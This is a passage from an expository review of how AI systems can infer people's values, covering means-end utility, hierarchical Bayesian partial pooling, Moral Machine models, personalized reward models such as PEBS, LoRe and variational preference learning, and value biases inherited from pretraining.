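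The sum should cover only the immediate effects of the outcome. Part of what makes flu bad for Miriam may be that she would miss work, and the −100 already includes this. Adding the vaccine's effect on her attendance as a separate term would count the missed work twice.

An ordinary utility function could record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. A system using inverse reinforcement learning might therefore infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then fail to predict that she would also wash her hands more often in an epidemic, or lose interest in the vaccine if a new strain made it useless.

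An observer can also infer from Miriam's getting the vaccine that she wants to avoid flu, but this is less certain than inferring the vaccine from the wish. She may want to protect her grandmother, or her employer may require the vaccine. The observer therefore needs a list of possible reasons and a prior over them.

### What the argument leaves open

To use this structure, a system must know what people believe. Suppose Miriam's neighbour dreads flu as much as she does but thinks the vaccine makes no difference. By the formula, vaccination is worth −3 to him, so he will refuse it. A system that knew his values but assumed he shared Miriam's beliefs would wrongly predict that he would accept it, and a system that saw only his refusal might conclude that he did not mind having flu.

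False beliefs also raise the question of which value the system should serve. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants to smoke only because he believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him do what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts. A model that represents values and beliefs separately can distinguish these two options, unlike one that records only a preference for smoking, but it cannot determine which the system should choose.

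A larger gap is that the formula takes r(o) as given. If someone keeps asking Miriam why she wants to be well, and why she wants what that leads to, she will eventually run out of answers, and the values she is left with must come from somewhere other than the means-end structure. De Font-Reaulx's argument against the common view that human values are irreducibly complex shows only that many of our values derive from others. Human values would then be simple if the basic ones were few, but it is uncertain whether they are. The paper's list of things people care about includes freedom of speech, national holidays and the survival of the tiger. A person might value the tiger's survival for its own sake, and then no other value would predict it.

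Even in the scorpion example, we know nothing about the cousin in particular, so our confidence that he values his health comes from outside the formula, from a belief about people in general. That belief is a population prior on basic values, which the upper level of a hierarchical model provides. A lack of precedents for an outcome is therefore less of an obstacle to statistical learning than de Font-Reaulx suggests, as long as there are precedents for the basic values the outcome affects.

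The structure is most helpful when an outcome affects all of a person's basic values in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could easily infer that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would damage almost everything they care about. The argument is persuasive, and the inference requires only rough knowledge of people's values. Predicting what someone would think of a device that recorded everything its wearer saw, making people safer but less private, is much harder. The answer depends on how much that person cares about safety and privacy, so the system needs weights as well as links.

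### One unseen case under both structures

The two structures can be combined, because the means-end formula can calculate the welfare of each person, which the Kleiman-Weiner model takes as an input. Suppose the woman with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is deciding for the first time whether to give up 2 units of welfare to pay for somebody else's vaccine. Flu would lower the other person's welfare by 100 units, so she expects them to gain 12 units if she believes the vaccine cuts their risk by 12 percentage points, but only 1 unit if she believes it cuts the risk by one point. The table shows the score for paying in each case, compared with 0 for not paying.

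| Who would receive the vaccine | She thinks it cuts the risk by 12 points | She thinks it cuts the risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| A cousin in her group | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| A stranger outside her group | −0.1 | −0.7 |

She pays only for her cousin, and only if she thinks the vaccine works. An observer who knew the weights she gives to other people's welfare, but not her beliefs about the vaccine, would expect her to favour her cousin but could not tell whether she would pay. Someone who knew her beliefs but not those weights could tell whether she would want the vaccine for herself, but not whether she would buy it for anyone else.

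Errors about group norms and errors about a person's beliefs also lead to different patterns of mistakes. If the model has the wrong norm for a group, it will make similar mistakes about many members of the group, in all kinds of cases. If it assumes the wrong belief, its mistakes will cluster around one topic, such as vaccines, and it may still correctly predict the person's generosity in other matters. A system that represented norms and beliefs separately could use the pattern of its mistakes to determine which to revise.

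Neither structure accounts well for how the same person changes between situations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a mother may put her own child first at home but must treat all the children equally when she accompanies a school trip. Their model would need different weights for the two roles. It also omits the idea that people deserve rewards in proportion to their efforts. The main model has no rules against certain acts, such as lying, although an appendix shows how to subtract a penalty for breaking one.

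### Goals as programs and Schwartz's ten values

A fixed list of six principles cannot represent a goal that nobody anticipated. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. The paper represents such goals as short computer programs that take a record of what someone did and return a score. The pieces of a program can combine in endless ways, and words such as "then" and "until" let it specify the order of events. In principle, such a program could represent keeping a promise, which is hard to do with a function that scores each moment separately.

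The researchers asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. People often reused the same structures. The five most common of the 126 distinct structures made up almost half of all occurrences, but half of the structures appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense. Many involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, and none involved stacking balls.

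Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. Raters could not distinguish its games from people's when the two were of a similar type, but found its more unusual games less human-like. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, using such a model as a prior for inferring people's goals, so that an observer would expect familiar pieces but could still recognise a new combination. They also say it is not obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school, and most values are at least as abstract.

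Schwartz's theory starts at the abstract level, with ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people close to oneself and resembles the weights on kin and group in the Kleiman-Weiner model. Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, and resembles the model's weight on everyone. The other eight values cover matters that the model treats as part of a person's welfare, such as whether someone would rather be safe or free.

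Schwartz's theory also arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together and opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict. A hierarchical model would represent this as correlations in the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights on power and universalism have a correlation of −0.5. If someone's weight on power is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for their weight on universalism is half a standard deviation below average, before they have made any choice that involves universalism. This guess is rough, because knowing the weight on power reduces the standard deviation of the weight on universalism by only 13%.

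## Using other people's answers to estimate one person's values

A group norm gives a system a first guess about someone it has never observed. As that person makes choices, the system must decide how far to move away from the guess. A few choices are too noisy to rely on alone, but using only the norm would treat everyone alike. The usual compromise is partial pooling, which estimates each person's values from a weighted mix of that person's data and everyone else's.

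### How much weight a person's own answers should get

Suppose a survey measures how much people care about animal welfare, on a scale where the average person scores 10. People's true positions have a variance of 4. Each answer varies around the person's true position with a variance of 16, because of mood, wording and carelessness, so the average of n answers from one person has a sampling variance of 16 / n.

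Partial pooling combines two averages:

estimate = w × (the person's own average) + (1 − w) × (the population average)

Write V for the sampling variance and B for the variance between people. Noise in the person's answers adds w² × V to the average squared error of the estimate. The person's real difference from the population adds (1 − w)² × B. Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second, and the total is smallest when w × V = (1 − w) × B. Solving for w gives

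w = B / (B + V)

If true positions and noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate.

The table shows the estimate for a woman whose answers average 15. The errors are averages over the whole population.

| Number of answers | Weight on her own answers | Estimate | Squared error using own answers only | Squared error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 11 | 16 | 3.2 |
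| 4 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 0.8 |

Estimating everyone's value as the population average would produce a squared error of 4. With one answer per person, using that average would therefore be much better than relying on the person's answer alone. With four answers, the two methods have the same error, and combining them halves it. With sixteen, other people's data add little.

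The weight in this example simplifies to n / (n + 4). Other people's data therefore act like four imaginary answers at the population average, just as α acted like a number of imaginary marbles.

The system can estimate B from the survey itself. If everyone gives four answers and people's averages have a variance of 8, noise accounts for 4 of that, and the remaining 4 comes from real differences between people. As with the marbles, this requires more than one answer from at least some people. Statisticians call this approach "empirical Bayes" because it estimates the prior from the data. A full hierarchical Bayesian model also tracks the uncertainty in B.

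The method predates its use in AI by decades. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein found a way to estimate several averages at once with a lower expected total error than the separate sample averages have, whatever the true values are. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris used it and related methods to predict baseball players' batting averages, among other things. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimates for some individuals can still get worse.

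### A test on moral dilemmas

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* tested partial pooling on judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes must stay on course or swerve, and the two choices kill different people or animals. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

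The model lists who would survive each choice, using 20 kinds of character and a few other factors, such as whether pedestrians were crossing on a red light. A fixed table converts these 24 entries into 18 abstract features. An elderly woman, for example, counts as both female and elderly. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The softmax rule converts these utilities into choice probabilities.

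As in the Kleiman-Weiner model, each person's weights vary around a group norm. This model also learns how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The researchers expect, for example, that a culture that puts a high weight on infants will also put one on pregnant women. A choice involving an infant can then change the model's prediction about a pregnant woman.

To test the model, the researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. The model learned from each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. Eight choices between two options cannot determine 18 weights, so the model had to rely heavily on other people's answers. The researchers compared it with three simpler models.

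| Model | What the weights apply to | Weights differ between people | Uses other people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | Characters | No | Yes |
| Shared feature weights | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Separate individual weights | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

The two models with shared weights differ only in abstraction, and the one with abstract features was more accurate, so its advantage comes from those features. The hierarchical model was more accurate still, which shows the benefit of letting people differ. It also beat the model that fits separate weights to each person, which shows the benefit of learning from others. As the sample grew, every model improved except the one with separate weights, which could not use one person's answers to learn about another. The paper plots the accuracies without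 stating them, so the direction of these gains is clearer than their size.

The last comparison also slightly overstates how much the hierarchy helps. The model with separate weights lacked both the learned norm and the learned correlations between features, and either could explain the gap. The researchers also treated each random sample of visitors as a single group, so the test shows that knowing about people in general helps, but not that knowing a particular country's norms does.

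In a further analysis of 1,727 visitors from the United States, people tended to take longer over dilemmas in which the choice was hard for the model to predict. A quick answer may therefore indicate a strong preference, and a system that used response times might need fewer answers to estimate a person's values. The researchers proposed this but did not test it.

In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt the model with data from a German study in which 201 people responded to dilemmas while driving a car in virtual reality. The rebuilt model correctly predicted 82% of the decisions not used to fit it, and did better than a model without the hierarchy and one with the same weight for every feature.

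Sivill then questioned the original prior's assumption that individuals are close to the group norm, which amounts to assuming a small B. In the survey example, a system that assumed a B of 1 when B was actually 4 would give four answers a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The model's predictions improved when Sivill used a prior that allowed for much larger differences between people.

The highest accuracy, 85.5%, came from adding participants' answers to a questionnaire about general principles, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. The model started each person's weights halfway between the group norm and the principles that person had endorsed. The questionnaire covered much the same issues as the dilemmas, which may explain why it helped even though van den Berg and colleagues found only a weak link between general values and behaviour. Accuracy varied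 considerably with how Sivill divided the data, so the improvement is uncertain.

In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) simulated populations of Moral Machine visitors and found that deep neural networks made better predictions than a hierarchical Bayesian model when the Bayesian model's assumptions did not match the simulated people.

### Adjusting a reward model to each rater

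Developers usually train a reward model on judgments from many people, and it then gives an answer the same score whoever is reading it. But people use rating scales differently. One rater may score nearly everything between 70 and 90, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used partial pooling to correct for this. (The name stands for "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage".) The method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a simple formula for each rater:

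predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

It estimates each rater's slope and offset from some of their ratings, then moves each towards its population average, using the weight B / (B + V).

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. Each person had given between 6 and 144 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the error on ratings withheld from the method.

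| Calibration | Error in points | Compared with shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| One formula shared by everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate formula for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the gain came from adjusting to individuals, and pooling added only 0.4 points. Pooling matters more for people with few ratings. A separate formula for each person needed about 20 ratings to match the shared formula, while partial pooling did better than the shared formula from five ratings onwards. With about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the shared formula, so Raj recommends using the shared formula until a person has given five ratings.

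Offsets differed between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while individual ratings scattered by about 23.5. The ratio of noise variance to the variance between raters is about 4.8, close to the ratio of 4 in the survey example. Other people's ratings therefore carry as much weight as about five of a person's own ratings when the system estimates that person's offset. The person's own data get a weight of 0.56 if they gave six ratings and 0.97 if they gave 144.

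The gain shrank in stricter tests, to 7.55% when the method predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones and to 5.88% when it predicted ratings in conversations it had not seen.

The results reflect people's rating habits more than their values. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and doing so helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information. A high offset means that someone gives high ratings in general, which reveals little about what they care about. Although the study is good evidence that partial pooling works on real ratings, it is weak evidence that the method can recover people's values.

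The method also ranks any two answers the same way for every rater whose slope is positive. Suppose the shared reward model gives a beef recipe 2 points and a lentil recipe 1. A rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 gets predicted ratings of 70 and 60, while one with a slope of 3 and an offset of 20 gets 26 and 23. The method predicts that both raters will prefer the beef recipe, even if one of them is vegetarian. The slope was positive for all but one of the 1,394 raters, so the method ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly with or without partial pooling.

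A system can avoid this limit by giving each person separate weights on several features, as the Moral Machine model does. Partial pooling would then start a vegetarian's weight on meat at the population average and move it as the person made choices, so it could become negative. Retraining also avoids the limit. When Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained two language models on the relabeled pairs, the models' accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by about 9 and 13 percentage points.

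The method failed in some tests with other base models (the language models that developers turn into reward models). These tests used a dataset that does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and length, as if they were five raters. When the reward models had learned to score coherence, the method increased the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result was inconclusive with Mistral-Small-22B, and the error fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium.

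The two reward models that failed gave nearly all answers similar scores, so the method had little variation to use. When Raj trained the same base models to score length instead, the error on coherence fell by about 42% in every case. In tests with ratings from identified people, the method reduced the error with all three base models Raj tried, including a smaller Llama model. The failures therefore show that this kind of correction depends on the underlying reward model, not that pooling across people fails with these base models.

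### The pull towards the majority

Partial pooling lowers the average error across people but makes larger errors for unusual people. Suppose a man's true position on animal welfare is 16, three standard deviations above the average. The system's estimate of his position will average 11.2 after one answer, 13 after four, and 14.8 after sixteen. With four answers, the average squared error for him is 10, compared with 4 if the system used only his own answers.

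Partial pooling does worse than a person's own answers only if the square of their distance from the average exceeds 2B + V. With four answers, this applies to the roughly 8% of people who are more than about 3.5 points from the average. But these are the people whose values a system is least likely to guess correctly without using their own answers.

The pull is also stronger for people who have given fewer answers. If two people both have a true position of 16 but one has given four answers and the other sixteen, the system's estimate for the first will be much closer to the average. Raj notes that if people from under-represented populations also tend to give fewer ratings, the method will move their estimates further towards everyone else's. In Raj's study, the method helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Some of those losses will be due to chance, but Raj recommends a separate check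 on minority raters wherever unusual views matter for a decision.

Efron and Morris described this problem in 1971, noting that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the mean of the prior. They proposed compromises between that estimate and the person's own average, one of which limits how far the estimate can move from that average. If the limit is 2 points and a man's four answers average 16, the estimate will be 14 instead of 13. Someone whose four answers average 12 still gets an estimate of 11, because the usual estimate is only 1 point from the average. The limit slightly increases the error among people whose answers were extreme by chance.

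Another option is a prior with heavier tails, under which extreme values are rare, but much less so than under a bell curve. This lets the model rely more on a person's answers when they clearly conflict with the norm. Sivill tried a Student-t distribution. Combined with the looser prior on spread, it was the most accurate of these priors on one division of the data, but the looser prior alone was more consistent.

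Minorities can lose influence a second time if a system combines the estimates to make one decision for everyone. One proposal for self-driving cars was to average people's preference weights and have the car follow the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this proposal in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, using a majority and a minority where each group's members agree among themselves. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge.

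A geometric example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each group's weights are an arrow, both arrows are the same length, and dilemmas of every kind are equally common. If the arrows are at right angles, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases. If they are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups want nearly opposite things, it wins only about 13%. People may also exaggerate their views to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every disputed case if this exaggeration settles at a point where nobody can gain by changing their answers.

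This second loss comes from the rule for combining people's values. It would remain even if the system had estimated every person's weights perfectly.

### When group labels help

A system can weaken the pull towards the majority by comparing each person with a more similar group. Suppose 20% of the population in the survey belong to a religious community whose members average 12.4 on animal welfare, while everyone else averages 9.4. If the variance within each group is 2.56, the overall average and variance are still 10 and 4.

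A typical member of the community gives one answer of 12.4. Pooling with the whole population produces an estimate of 10.5, while pooling within the community produces the correct one, 12.4. Another member holds the view typical of outsiders and gives one answer of 9.4. Pooling with the whole population produces an estimate of 9.9, but pooling within the community produces 12.0, and still produces 10.2 after sixteen answers averaging 9.4. The community label has become a stereotype because the system gives it too much weight in its estimate of her values.

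Averaged over everyone in this example, the label still reduces the squared error after one answer from 3.2 to 2.2. It helps that much because it accounts for 36% of the variation between people. Labels explained far less in Raj's data. The study compared raters' slopes and offsets with their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation.

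If membership of the religious community explained 1.8% of the variation, the two groups' averages would differ by only about 0.7 points instead of 3, and using the label would reduce the squared error only from 3.20 to 3.15. A model that learned how much people vary within and between groups would give the label very little influence, but one whose designers had assumed that members of a group are nearly alike would keep pulling its estimates of individuals towards the group's norm, even though the norm is almost no help in predicting their values.

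Group labels can still matter for values. The slopes and offsets for these ratings mostly describe how people use a scale, and moral views may differ more between groups. Delton and colleagues, for example, found that students favoured close friends over acquaintances much more than the Shuar did. A label could therefore help to predict one value but not another, so a model should learn the differences between groups separately for each value.

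A system can also look for groups in people's answers instead of relying on labels. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a version for each approach. The model represents each person's preferences as a partial order, in which some pairs of options may have no ranking. It learns from the data how closely individuals follow a common order, on a scale from 0 (independent preferences) to 1 (identical preferences). When there are no labels, the second version sorts people into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance.

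Some indirect evidence suggests that groups learned from people's answers can help. In the strict test with unseen conversations, P-GenRM, a reward model that uses prototypes learned from users' data, reduced the error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for Raj's method. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the prototypes may not be the only reason for the larger reduction.

Learned groups can create stereotypes too. In the version Li and colleagues propose for clustering people, everyone in a cluster has the same underlying order of preferences. If someone agrees with their cluster about nine things but disagrees about a tenth, the model will still assign them the cluster's view on the tenth, however often they say otherwise, unless it moves them to another cluster. Letting individuals vary around the cluster's order would avoid this, but the model would then need enough answers from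 each person to place them in a cluster and to estimate how they differ from it.

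## How preference learning in AI acquires its prior

The Moral Machine model uses 18 features that its designers chose. Developers who train reward models for AI systems rarely write such a list. They start with a language model trained on a vast amount of text and let people's choices determine which features of an answer matter. The resulting system still has a prior over human values, but the prior is harder to see. Part of it lies in the pretrained network, part in the form of the reward function, and part in earlier raters' preferences.

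### One reward function for everyone

As Liu and colleagues describe, a developer builds a standard reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single score. In the simplest version, the network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The developer then fits the weights to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

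All raters share the same weights. In a hierarchical model, this would amount to fixing the variance between people at zero, so that a person's own answers never count for more than anyone else's. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer formal answers and 30% always prefer casual ones. The pooled model fits their choices best if it scores formal answers 0.85 points higher. It then predicts that anyone will choose the formal answer with probability 0.70, even someone who has just chosen the casual answer twenty times. If the raters are evenly split, as in an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), the two answers get about the same score, which suits neither group.

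A single score cannot represent some disagreements. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which pooled preferences run in a circle. Three raters could produce such a circle if, from best to worst, one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To match these shares, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible.

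Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error has two parts. One comes from differences between answers that the model's features don't capture, and the other from disagreement that no single score can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal more circular preferences. In tests on people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Each of the three raters above has a consistent ranking, so a model with a separate reward function for each would avoid the second kind of error.

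### A few reward functions, mixed differently

Learning a whole reward function for each person would take far too many answers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose learning a small set of reward functions that everyone shares, called basis functions, and a short list of weights for each person:

reward for a person = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + … + w_B × R_B

One basis function might favour detailed answers and another brief ones. Each person's weights on these functions cannot be negative and must add up to one. For a new person, the system keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only the weights. The basis functions take the place of the abstract level because they determine how people can differ. However, the method has no group norm, so it gives a newcomer the weights that best fit their few answers, without pulling them towards the average.

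Bose and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new simulated users who gave nine answers each. It predicted 93.3% of their other choices when their tastes were very diverse, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. But each simulated user's taste was a mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes.

On PRISM, which records real people's preferences, LoRe's published accuracy was 71.0% with about four comparisons from each new person, against 61.0% for the pooled model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, later found an error in the released code. The code formatted the rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the chosen answers as ordinary text, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. They report, citing correspondence with LoRe's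 developers, that this error affected the published figures. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they had started with.

Eldagla and colleagues also built a version that is closer to the hierarchical models. Each person's weights are the sum of a population term and a personal deviation. A penalty on large deviations has much the same effect as partial pooling. They applied this version to PRISM and to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. Half of those 200 had given at least 225 comparisons.

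On Community Alignment, the population term alone was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, and removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations did not help even without the penalty, or for people with more than 250 comparisons. In a separate test with 60 newcomers, fitting a deviation to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population term alone, and fitting one to 50 comparisons brought no improvement.

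The method can find personal differences when they are strong. In a simulation where users often had opposite tastes, a reward function fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, while a single function for all users predicted 52%. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real people's preferences may differ more subtly, or in ways these features do not capture.

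This result fits Raj's finding that most of the gain from adjusting to individual raters came from accounting for how they used the rating scale. The result seems to conflict with the Moral Machine results, where individual weights improved predictions after only eight judgments. The difference may be because the same 18 weights apply to every dilemma, while two conversations with a chatbot may have almost nothing in common.

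The form of the weights also matters. With one basis function and no negative weights, the model must rank answers the same way for everyone. In the simulation with opposite tastes, LoRe with one basis function was right 51% of the time, while the version that allowed negative weights was right 89% of the time. Adding a second basis function eliminated this difference, because one function could then reward what the other penalised.

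### Networks that infer a person from a few answers

Variational preference learning replaces the list of weights with a position in an abstract space. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together. An encoder reads several of a person's comparisons and outputs a bell curve over possible positions. The second network takes a position and an answer, and outputs a reward. Training favours accurate predictions but penalises the encoder for moving a person's bell curve far from a common prior. That prior and the second network's mapping from positions to rewards together serve as the abstract level.

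A new user would answer two to eight survey questions. In one test, Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of user, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. They kept mainly the pairs of answers on which the two disagreed. With GPT-2, a small early language model, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 50%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

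Because the encoder's output includes a measure of uncertainty, the system can choose which questions to ask. Asking whether someone prefers a polite answer to a rude one reveals little if nearly everyone prefers the polite one. In a simulated navigation task, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

These tests involved very few types of user. With 1,000 new simulated users of very diverse tastes, Bose and colleagues found that variational preference learning was right 86.5% of the time, almost exactly the same as a pooled model. They were testing a rival to their own method, but there is other evidence of a failure that would produce such a result. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder sometimes gives everyone the same position, and the second network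 then ignores it. This can be checked by reversing all of a person's choices. If the estimated position stays the same, it carries no information about that person, and the system is effectively a pooled reward model.

Both methods belong to a broader family that uses data from many people or tasks to learn how to learn about a new one. In the late 2010s, researchers applied this idea, called meta-learning, to inverse reinforcement learning. They trained on demonstrations of many related tasks to find a starting point that served as the prior, so that a few demonstrations of a new task would be enough to infer its reward function.

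Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, remove the separate fitting step. They train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on comparisons from many kinds of people. Given a new person's comparisons as part of its input, the network predicts that person's next choice without any change to its parameters. Those parameters store what the network has learned about people in general.

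For each comparison, the simplest version of the network subtracts the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one. It averages these differences and multiplies the average by a table of numbers to estimate the person's weights. Training adjusts only this table, which then stays fixed.

Sun and colleagues prove that for some people, this network's predictions stay wrong however many of their choices it receives. Suppose two answers differ only in length, always by one unit, and a woman's weight on length is 1. She chooses the longer answer with probability 0.73 under the softmax rule with β = 1. If a longer choice counts as +1 and a shorter one as −1, her choices average 0.46, so the network must multiply by 2.16 to recover her weight. For a man whose weight is 4, the average is 0.96, and multiplying by 2.16 gives only 2.1. The network would predict that he chooses the longer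 answer with probability 0.89, but the true probability is 0.98. If he also cared about other features, its predictions of how he would trade them off against length could also be wrong.

Sun and colleagues' proof covers only networks that use a fixed multiplication, so it supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unfamiliar people. In the example, the average of 0.96 determines the man's weight, and a network that could apply the right curve would recover it. Larger networks may still fail in practice. In simulations, GPT-2 predicted 93% of choices by people like those in its training data but only 69% by people of a new kind.

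Their remedy, which the Moral Machine researchers had already suggested, is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. Under that model, dividing the average choice by the average response time and multiplying by a constant gives the difference in reward. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for the new kind of person rose to 88%.

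Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive a random item from the pair they chose. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy for people left out of training.

| Comparisons given to the network | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The network needed more data than the number of comparisons suggests. The "new person" was a small group that the researchers treated as one type. All participants had also rated every food beforehand, and the features came from those ratings, so the network started with direct information about what they liked. Response times may be less useful for chatbot answers, since people take longer to read a long answer whatever they think of it.

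### Values written in words

All of these methods represent a person as a list of numbers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) instead uses a short written description. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second language model, trained on ratings from many other people, predicts the person's remaining ratings from the profile. The abstract level is the vocabulary of values and what the two models have learned about how those values apply to particular cases.

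The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person improved predictions. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments, profiles kept more than 70% of the improvement from the ratings themselves. Profiles predicted better than demographic details on every dataset that included both, except the one on American political opinions, where party affiliation is very informative. The number of ratings behind each profile varied at random from two upwards, so the study does not establish how many answers a new person would need to give.

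Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. For political opinions and toxic language, two groups kept more than half of the improvement, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. The political groups closely matched people's ideology, although the method had no access to it. The groups for toxic language mixed people from different demographic groups. For hate speech and moral judgments, even eight groups predicted much worse than individual profiles, so a few types may describe people's values adequately in some areas and poorly in others.

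A profile is only useful as an explanation if its wording determines the predictions. To check this, the researchers gave a language model two profiles and two sets of predictions, and asked which went together. One case asked whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. One profile prioritized the collective good and the other individual liberty, while one set of predictions leaned heavily towards "moral" and the other towards "immoral". The language model matched profiles to predictions correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. A human judge might do worse, because two language models may share associations that people lack.

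A readable profile can still be wrong about someone's reasons. A woman who rates crude jokes as harmless might care about free speech, or just enjoy them. If the profile lists free speech as her reason when she just enjoys the jokes, the system could wrongly predict that she would defend a political speaker she dislikes. She could correct the error by editing one line of the profile, which she could not do if the system represented her as a position in an abstract space.

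How a system generalises also depends on which cases it treats as similar. If a learner represents reading a friend's diary and reading her emails as similar acts, it can learn that the first is wrong and infer that the second is too. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, trained artificial agents to choose among actions described in words, with rewards based on people's judgments of ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. Representing actions more as people do helped agents generalise to new actions and made them safer during learning. A similarity measure of this kind is a structured prior without named values, because it specifies which actions should receive similar judgments but not what those judgments should be.

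### The prior that comes from text

Language models are trained on many arguments, novels and advice columns, so they may already contain a usable prior over human values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the models do contain a prior, which differs from one model to another.

Researchers had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships. In one pair with the same developer and the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants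 of "Love". The original language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any training on preferences.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to find out how much human feedback it takes to override this prior. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then both models still differed from a third, Qwen. These tests used very short answers, and the training experiments measured only two kinds of value, so other differences could be easier or harder to remove.

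The pretrained model also influences the final system by a second route. In the form of RLHF that penalises drifting from the starting point, the ideal result of training is

P(answer after training) is proportional to P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

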